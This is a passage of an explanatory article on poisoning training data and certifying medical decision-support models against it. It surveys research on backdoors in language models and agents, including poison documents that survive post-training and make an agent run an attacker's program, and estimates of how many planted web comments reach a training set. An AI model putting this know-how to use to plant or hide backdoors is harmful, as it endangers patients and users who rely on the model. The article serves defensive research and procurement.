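# Certifying decision-support models against poisoned training data

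## What would it mean to certify a model against poisoned training data?

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. In a better-known kind of attack, someone alters an input to a finished model, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign so that a car misreads it. A poisoner needs no access to the finished model, because the fault is already in what the model has learned. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, language models and models that use tables of medical and financial records.

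Poisoning is most serious for decision-support models, which advise a person who makes or approves a consequential decision. A hospital that buys such a model might reasonably ask the supplier to certify it against poisoning. But "certify" has two quite different meanings, and neither kind of certificate is much use until the buyer knows which attacks it covers.

### How a few records can steer a model

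Inside a model are adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process of setting them. Developers show the model a batch of examples with known answers, measure how wrong its outputs are with a formula called the loss, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. Then they take the next batch. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, write one such step in roughly this form:

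θ₁ = θ₀ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ, θ₀), yᵢ)

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the parameters before and after the step. B is the batch, xᵢ an example, yᵢ its known answer, f the model, L the loss and α a small step size. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss on one example rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the model a little less wrong on that example.

A poisoner can influence the model because each training update sums a term from every example in the batch, and nothing in the formula separates honest terms from dishonest ones. Someone who writes one example in a batch of a hundred can have much more than one percent of the influence, because the terms differ in size and the honest examples may have little effect on how the model treats an unusual combination of features. If that combination appears only in the poisoned records, the model learns how to treat it from those records alone.

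In a fictional example, twenty hospitals each contribute 2,500 patient records, 50,000 in all, to train a shared model. Each record holds data such as vital signs and laboratory results, with a label for whether the patient later developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the ward, the model takes a new patient's data and recommends whether to raise a sepsis alert, but a nurse or doctor makes the decision.

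Real projects look much like this. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes sepsis models built from a research database of more than 200,000 intensive-care stays. The models use 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis will begin in the next six hours. Developers frequently retrain sepsis tools as patient data drift, the paper notes, so a poisoner gets another chance with each retraining.

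### What the attacker wants

The crudest goal is to degrade the model's performance overall. The twenty hospitals would get a model that raises alerts more or less at random, and staff would eventually stop trusting it and turn it off. NIST classes this as an availability attack and notes that people can usually detect it from ordinary performance figures, since these drop for everyone.

A targeted attack makes the model give wrong answers on chosen cases without changing its answers on the rest. The target may be a single patient or a whole subpopulation, such as everyone on dialysis, for whom the model would stop recommending alerts. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with these patients' data when they arrive on the ward.

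A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch added to an image. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, poisoned less than 5% of the training data for models that predict whether hospital patients will die. Their average attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output, was 97%. The same poison worked against logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, without any knowledge of the models, and the poisoned records were statistically similar to the genuine ones. In the fictional consortium, 5% of the data is exactly one hospital's share.

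According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to put the trigger in those inputs. This requirement offers some protection when the trigger is a strange string of characters, but much less when it is something ordinary, such as a common drug, because patients' medication lists will already include it. A backdoor with such an ordinary trigger is hard to distinguish from a targeted attack on a subpopulation.

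### What the attacker can do and know

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want. Attackers differ in how many records they can affect and whether they can add new ones or only alter existing ones. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish bounded attackers, who can change the values in a record only by a limited amount, from unbounded ones, who can insert whatever they like. If an outside party assigns the labels, the attacker is limited to clean-label poison, examples whose labels look correct to a human reviewer. Some attackers can also change the training code or the model's parameters, and a guarantee about data does not cover those attacks.

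Mathematical guarantees usually assume the worst about what an attacker knows. Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's design, its starting parameters, the full dataset and all the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but a guarantee that holds against someone who knows everything also holds against someone who knows less, so the defender doesn't have to guess what an attacker knows.

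In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat routine insiders as the main threat in health care. Radiology technicians, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators can insert bad data through their jobs but cannot access the model's code or the machines that train it. When many institutions train a model together while each keeps its own data on site, the researchers assume that one institution is compromised and the rest are honest. Their scenarios are projections rather than documented incidents, with motives ranging from harming a particular group of patients to personal financial gain.

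In the sepsis consortium, one of their attackers would be a clerk who can alter perhaps 50 records at a single hospital, and the other would be a hospital whose entire contribution of 2,500 records is suspect. Evidence that is enough to certify a model against the clerk may be worthless against the hospital, so nobody can check a claim that a model is "certified against poisoning" unless the claim specifies a threat model.

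### Two senses of "certify"

To certify a product ordinarily means to approve it. A regulator, an auditor or the buyer's own experts review mixed evidence, decide that it is good enough for the intended use, and sign off. Legal requirements for this evidence vary, but Abtahi and colleagues find that clinical validation and regulatory approval rarely require testing against deliberate attack.

In the research literature, a certificate is a proof that a given prediction would stay the same under any change to the training data within a stated limit. Once someone has set the limit, certification involves no judgement.

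The two senses are easy to confuse, but a buyer should keep them separate. A valid proof can cover the wrong attacker, and an approval can rest on weak evidence even when it addresses the right one. Most of the evidence is empirical. NIST points out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the strongest kind found in cryptography, and that developers have adopted many defences because they appear to work.

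Now for the mathematical certificate itself. Let D be the training set that the developers used, and let f(D, x) be the output for input x of the model that their procedure produces from D. Let d(D, D′) measure how far another training set D′ lies from D. A certificate of radius r for the input x is a proof that

f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ r.

The certificate guarantees that the model would have given this patient the same advice whichever training set within distance r the developers had used. The certified radius is the largest r that the certificate covers.

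The meaning of a certified radius depends on how d counts changes to the training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates from a vote among separately trained models, and they define d as the number of records that appear in one training set but not in the other. Adding or deleting a record therefore adds one to d, while altering a record adds two, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one. If the model advises an alert for a patient with a certified radius of 12, neither twelve insertions nor six alterations could have changed that advice. The clerk's 50 altered records amount to a distance of 100, and a hospital that replaces its whole contribution produces a distance of 5,000.

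A certificate can still protect the patient if D, the data in hand, is already poisoned. Let C be the clean training set that would have existed without the attack. If the attacker's changes amount to at most r, then C lies within distance r of D, because distance is the same in both directions, and the certificate covers it. The patient therefore gets the advice that the clean model would have given, provided the developers hold the rest of the training procedure fixed. Nobody needs to know what C looked like, which is the most attractive feature of certification for a buyer who will never see a guaranteed clean copy of the data.

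Certified advice may still be wrong. A model trained on unpoisoned data can miss a case of sepsis, and that wrong prediction can have a very large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is both correct and certified at a given radius.

The lack of a certificate does not prove that an attack exists. Sosnin and colleagues explain this with two terms from logic. A method is sound if it certifies a property only when the property is true, and complete if it certifies the property whenever it is true. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so some patients without a certificate are safe anyway. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training.

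### One patient or the average

Levine and Feizi contrast their certificates with work from 2017 that also used the phrase "certified defense" but bounded overall accuracy, assuming that test cases and clean training data come from similar distributions. A bound on overall accuracy does not guarantee the prediction for any individual patient.

The difference between guaranteeing overall accuracy and certifying individual predictions matters on a ward. Suppose a supplier could guarantee 95% accuracy whatever the poisoner does. Over 10,000 patients, that allows about 500 errors, and the guarantee doesn't stop the attacker from choosing who is affected, so all 500 could be dialysis patients. If a patient's input has its own certificate, the attacker can't make that patient one of the errors.

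But a one-patient certificate is pessimistic, since it lets the attacker use every available change on that patient. Say the model is right about 900 of 1,000 test patients and 700 of those carry a certificate at radius 12, for a certified accuracy of 70%. An attacker with twelve changes might be able to flip any one of the other 200 correct answers, but not necessarily all 200 with the same twelve changes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate for this situation, which is a lower bound on the share of a group of inputs that stay correct when the attacker is limited to one set of changes for all of them. The collective certificate suits a hospital that fears general degradation, while the individual certificate is more appropriate for a patient whom somebody might want to harm.

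### Why advice differs from automation

How much this matters depends partly on how often the doctor, who makes the final decision, notices bad advice.

Doctors do seem to catch most absurd advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and an AI display that recommended drug doses for sepsis. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe recommendations were extreme under- or overdoses, which an attacker who wanted results would avoid, and the researchers warn that testing such extremes may overstate how often doctors would intervene.

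Plausible errors mislead people much more often. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. The experimenters planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors, who scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but its age hardly matters because the experimenters planted the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography study that found a far larger effect. When the supposed AI suggested the wrong category, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

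Doctors may not notice that a model's output is wrong, even when they see how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 doctors and a fictitious drug. An AI label marked each of 60 invented patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The label was meaningless, because in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw every outcome but still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

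Some evidence shows that human review repairs part of the damage from bad advice, by an amount that depends on the task and on how the advice appears on the screen. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave US critical-care doctors weak advice on difficult sepsis cases. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model. Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a reliability rating derived from three other models scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

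Human review works poorly for the sepsis alert. A recommended dose can be obviously wrong, but the alert model has only two possible outputs, and both are plausible for a patient who might or might not be getting sicker. Staff therefore can't tell a "no alert" caused by poisoning from a correct one. The supplier needs evidence about the model itself and can't rely on staff to catch plausible errors.

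### Four kinds of evidence

That evidence comes in four kinds. Tests run the finished model on cases with known answers, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour. Data checks look for suspicious records before training, and are paired with provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Proofs provide mathematical certificates. Trigger searches examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor, often with white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal computations as well as its outputs.

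## How does poison get into training data, and how little is enough?

A certificate protects a buyer only if its radius is at least as large as the attack the buyer wants to guard against. To choose a radius, the buyer must roughly estimate how many records an attacker could change and how many changes an attack needs to succeed.

Both numbers depend on how the developers train the model. The sepsis model in the fictional consortium learns only from 50,000 hospital records. A language model that summarises notes or answers doctors' questions is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant. A hospital may then fine-tune it, training it a little further on the hospital's own documents. Different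 people can tamper with the data at each stage.

### The ways in

Almost anyone can add text to pretraining data by publishing it on the web. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was a practical danger. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and publish whatever they like there. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a widely used pretraining dataset called Dolma.

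Many people can add to hospital records, even though the records are not on the open web. Abtahi and colleagues point out that a medical training set may draw on hundreds of collection points, including clinics, imaging centres, pathology laboratories and devices in patients' homes. An attacker might not need a job at any of them. In one of the researchers' hypothetical scenarios, 200 to 500 recruits book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Transcription software adds their stories to the records, and the health system later retrains its models on them. The researchers estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but they give the scenario their lowest confidence rating and know of no precedent. The scenario is mainly useful as a reminder that accurately transcribed records can still poison a model if what patients say is false.

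Poison can also enter through user feedback, since developers often retrain models on corrections and ratings. In a second scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a language model, so that the model favours certain drugs. Because datasets at this stage are small, the attacker's share could be as high as 20%.

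Developers can also download datasets or models that are already poisoned. Few train everything from scratch. Instead, they get datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) from public hubs such as Hugging Face. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuned models on these hubs can contain backdoors. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, backdoors in pretrained models can persist when other developers adapt those models to new tasks. A hospital that builds its own model will probably start from someone else's, so it is exposed too.

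Microsoft published two reports on this kind of attack in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents, language models that write and run code, execute an attacker's programs. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent without poisoned data, by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a network. Certificates about training data do not cover such edits.

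### From a comment box to a training set

Getting text onto the web is much easier than getting it into a training set, because developers throw away most of what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an attacker's text would reach the training set if the attacker posted it as comments under other people's web pages.

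They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words, rather than posting anything online. They then ran the pages through the openly available tools behind Dolma 3, a recent version of the dataset.

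The first tool reduces a page to plain text, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived it. Then came the filters. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language check let through 40.4% of those, and a quality score let through 47.1% of what remained. Together the filters passed 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set is the product of the stages:

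0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to make about 190,000 attempts, which automated commenting software can easily do. The actual work is less than this, because most of those attempts land on pages with no comments, which the software can skip with almost no effort. The attacker has to get about 6,300 comments published, which is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055).

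In another respect, the estimate is too generous to the attacker, because the 3.4% counts pages that display comments, and many of those would not accept one from a stranger. In a separate sample reported by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, took posts without an account. If the attacker is limited to such pages, the number of attempts rises to roughly 840,000, while the number of published comments stays at about 6,300. Moderators and spam filters would delete some of these comments, but the researchers could not measure how many without posting on live sites. Even so, several thousand comments is a small spam campaign.

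Whether poison gets into training data depends heavily on the route. Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to online advertising and ruled it out as a route. They found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

The figure of 250, which comes from Souly and colleagues, is a weaker part of the argument. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments) and consisted largely of gibberish, while the comments in the survival estimate were fluent and averaged under 40 words. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 comments of that length would plant a backdoor, and gibberish might survive less often than fluent text. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their quality. When the researchers tried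 this on poisoned pages, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them, while plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets of between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the trained model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

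The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset, a share more than twenty times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models.

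A model learns how to treat an unusual feature mainly from the examples that contain it, so adding more clean text does little to dilute the poison. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution. So as a dataset grows, an attacker has more places to insert poisoned documents but doesn't need to insert many more.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage a hospital is more likely to carry out itself. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the curve they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed barely rises with the dataset's size, growing as the logarithm of its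 logarithm. They caution that other curves would fit as well.

This result may not carry over to an attack on a patient. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and it would be no use to someone who wants a model to quietly withhold a sepsis alert. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour takes more documents and whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a small test of the second question, they fine-tuned a model with the language-switching backdoor on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But those examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write them.

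Abtahi and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, estimating that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model whatever the size of its dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. In their example, 250 of the 20,000 samples from one of fifty institutions are poisoned, which is 0.025% of the combined data.

This estimate is less certain than it looks because it rests mainly on general machine-learning studies, including the one by Souly and colleagues, and much of the evidence comes from standard image collections and text datasets instead of hospital data. An attack using 100 documents in pretraining failed, which shows that the bottom of the range is not always enough. A sepsis model that learns from vital signs and laboratory results is very different from a language model, and the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt it could be higher or lower.

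Still, a few hundred records is a sensible working figure until someone measures a better one. The certified radius of 12 in the previous section's example would guarantee nothing against an attack of that size. The clerk who can alter 50 records falls below the estimated range, and the hospital that controls 2,500 is far above it.

### Poison that survives post-training

Souly and colleagues tested crude backdoors and mostly stopped at the end of a single training stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a more harmful backdoor through to a finished product in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The models used the design of the open Qwen3 family and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

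The researchers then post-trained every model on clean data. The models first imitated good answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse ones, and finally practised tasks with a reward for commands that worked. Each model became an agent that turns a user's request into commands for a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

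The most effective poison stated a rule in ordinary prose. These are its success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs:

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
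| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's most prominent figures, such as 92.7%, count a test prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. This makes sense for an agent that runs all day for many users, since the attacker may need to succeed only once. A doctor will often ask about a patient once, so the single-try figures are a better guide for decision support. They are much lower, though a single-try rate of 50.9% would still be a disaster. The results also varied a lot between runs. For the middle model, the 32-try rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

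The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which almost never occurs by chance, so an attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which would turn up naturally on that company's machines. In a hospital, the equivalent would be the name of a common drug. The file path trigger worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the models had learned the general pattern.

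However, some of the gap between the two triggers in the table probably arises because the malicious command fit one set of prompts better than the other. The prompts with ordinary triggers were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural. The prompts with rare triggers were unrelated jobs such as checking files, and the researchers had rejected any that involved downloading or installing something.

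The way the poison taught the behaviour made an even larger difference. Hu and colleagues compared stated rules with demonstrations. The stated rules appeared in documents such as forum answers and change logs, which mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the malicious command. The demonstrations were mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, stated rules reached 92.7% in 32 tries and demonstrations reached 3.2%. With the rare trigger, demonstrations reached 0.0%.

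The researchers hypothesize that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false "fact" learned in pretraining, though they did not test this separately. If they are right, the more durable poison is also harder to filter out, because it reads like ordinary documentation.

These results required a lot of poison. At this scale, 0.1% is about 500,000 short documents, or 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. At the 0.13% inclusion rate from Graf and colleagues, an attacker posting comments would have to make nearly 400 million attempts to get that many documents included. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on the largest model, using the rare trigger and stated rules. With the full dose, the malicious command appeared in 32 tries for 20.0% of prompts. With a tenth of the dose the rate was 0.8%, and with 2,500 documents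 it was 1.4%. These were single runs, so the slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise.

Souly and colleagues show that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a crude backdoor before post-training. Hu and colleagues show that a harmful backdoor can survive post-training, strongly at a very large dose and weakly at 2,500 documents. Even together, the two papers don't show that 250 web pages can plant a lasting, harmful backdoor in a finished assistant.

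### Are larger models more at risk?

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues found that the success of poisoning attacks rises steeply with model size, and they expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data shifted this rate by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the shift (about 40%) remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points (about 14%) in the largest.

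Three possible explanations can be ruled out. The 32-try measure exaggerates the attacker's success, but the single-try rates of Hu and colleagues also rise with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Their post-training had more stages, but the later stages changed little. The largest model was at 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Less exposure to poison doesn't explain why the larger models of Graf and colleagues kept less of the effect. Each model received training data in proportion to its size, so the largest was trained on about twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

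The amount of training relative to model size is harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for their smallest model and 25 for their largest. Graf and colleagues held the ratio at about 40. The larger models in Hu and colleagues' work therefore had both more parameters and less training per parameter, and either difference could affect how well a backdoor lasts.

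The papers also measure different things. Graf and colleagues compare each model before and after fine-tuning, so they can calculate what share of the effect remained. Hu and colleagues can't do this, because a model fresh from pretraining can't handle the agent's conversation format and seldom produces the malicious command even if the backdoor is there. Their larger models may have kept more of the poison through fine-tuning or learned it better during pretraining.

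But the most likely explanation is that the two teams planted different kinds of poison. Hu and colleagues planted a specific action tied to a specific trigger, and clean post-training data is unlikely to affect it. Graf and colleagues planted a general leaning with no trigger, which ordinary chat training could plausibly remove because it teaches a model how to answer all sorts of questions. The format may matter too. The poison of Graf and colleagues always took the form of questions and answers, which resembles the demonstrations that did so badly for Hu and colleagues. But even those demonstrations did slightly better in the largest model, so format alone doesn't explain the different results.

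A supplier therefore can't cite a model's size as evidence of safety. The experiments of Hu and colleagues are the closer match for a backdoor that fires on a particular drug or diagnosis, and they suggest that larger models are at more risk. Those of Graf and colleagues are the closer match for a mild preference between two vaccines, and their results are more reassuring. The model sizes in the two papers barely overlap, and all are tiny by commercial standards. Planting both kinds of poison in the same models, with the same amount of training per parameter, would do much to resolve the disagreement.

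## Would ordinary testing notice a poisoned model?

If a few hundred poisoned records can corrupt a model, a buyer needs a way to tell whether that has happened. Suppliers usually offer a held-out test as the first evidence. The developers set some cases aside before training, run the finished model on them and count how often it is right. Held-out tests are easy to run and good at exposing accidental errors, but they are less good at exposing errors in cases that somebody has deliberately chosen for the model to get wrong.

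### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a perfect score leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. If the fictional sepsis model makes no errors on 10,000 held-out patients, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.03%. If the twenty hospitals see 100,000 patients a year, that still allows up to 30 failures a year.

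The bound holds only for patients like those in the test. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one input per million, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 test patients carries it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of tests, the backdoor has no effect on the model's score. A tester would need about three million patients for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

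Even testing on three million patients might not reveal a backdoor, because an attacker who can write the trigger into a record decides how often it appears on the ward. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats sample size as separate from the condition that test inputs represent the inputs the model will receive in use, which a backdoor is designed to break.

The sepsis model would never get a perfect score. If it is wrong about 10% of patients, the tester expects 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, and chance alone can move that count by about 60 in either direction. An attack that added 30 errors would be indistinguishable from this variation, even though 30 errors is a rate of 0.3%, ten times the bound that a perfect score would give. The tester can apply the rule of three only to failures that a clean model almost never makes, such as recommending a tenfold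 overdose, and not to missed cases of sepsis.

Buyers should also ask how the supplier arrived at a reported failure rate of 0%. It could be 0.4% rounded down, which is 40 failures in 10,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that some zero and near-zero results published by AI developers rest on repeated attempts at a single task, which are not independent cases.

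When the output is free text, another AI model often does the marking, and it makes mistakes of its own. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the failure rate the judge reports, R_J, and the true rate, R_M:

R_J = R_M · TPR + (1 − R_M) · FPR

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. If a judge catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm, finding no failures in 10,000 cases gives an upper bound of 0.0375% on the failure rate, compared with 0.03% for a perfect judge. That difference is small, but it becomes large if the judge misses the kind of error the attacker planted.

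### Medical misinformation that exam questions missed

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It used The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. The Pile includes both moderated sources, such as PubMed's medical abstracts, and sources open to an attacker, such as web pages from Common Crawl.

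The researchers picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. For some topics in each field, the team had GPT-3.5-turbo write fake articles whose advice contradicted accepted medicine, and kept the other topics as controls. Each batch of 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

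The researchers then trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on clean data and six on poisoned data. For each field, they trained one model with 0.5% of all training tokens poisoned and another with 1%. To measure harm, they had each model continue from the opening words of a sentence about a topic's symptoms, risks, diagnosis or treatment, and people read hundreds of the resulting passages. The poisoned models produced harmful passages more often than the clean model on the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, on other medical topics too.

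In further runs the team targeted only vaccines and kept lowering the dose of poisoned data. The smallest dose with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, in a model of 4 billion parameters. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the finding that one million of 100 billion tokens, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The 4.8 must mean percentage points, since a relative rise that small could not reach significance with a few hundred passages. In a digest for doctors, Carew gives the P value as 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Because the team tested a series of doses, that is fairly weak evidence for the exact threshold. The evidence that small doses increase harmful content is considerably stronger, since it includes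 the results at higher doses.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean one on every benchmark. The benchmarks included MedQA (1,273 questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (4,183 from entrance exams), PubMedQA (500 questions about research abstracts) and two medical parts of MMLU, a general exam (272 and 265 questions). Hu and colleagues also found benchmark scores unchanged in their backdoored agents.

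These exams would miss the poison for mundane reasons. On a test of 272 questions, luck alone can move the score by about five percentage points, and few of the questions concern any one attacked topic. Models this small also probably answer licensing questions little better than by guessing, in which case they had hardly any knowledge for the poison to damage. A stronger model's score could drop further, so the unchanged scores are weaker evidence about today's medical models than the headlines suggested.

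Human readers had little trouble finding the poison, though, when they prompted the models about the attacked topics and read the answers. The exams did not detect it because their questions covered other topics and used a multiple-choice format, which is unlike what a doctor would type.

### Checking each answer against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried several standard remedies on their poisoned models. They told one model to follow evidence-based medicine and supplied it with relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million. They fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced the harmful output. The trials were small and the models had no training in following instructions, so the remedies might work better in a finished assistant.

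The researchers' own proposal is to screen the model's output without changing the model. The system checks the output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triplets, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. GPT-4 extracts the triplets from a passage, and a smaller model matches each one to the closest concepts and relations in the graph, which holds 416,302 triplets about 21,706 concepts. If the graph doesn't contain the claim, the system flags it. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says this works with any language model.

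The checker caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and its F1 score was 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful passages that the checker flags, with precision, the share of flagged passages that are in fact harmful:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · 0.803 · 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857

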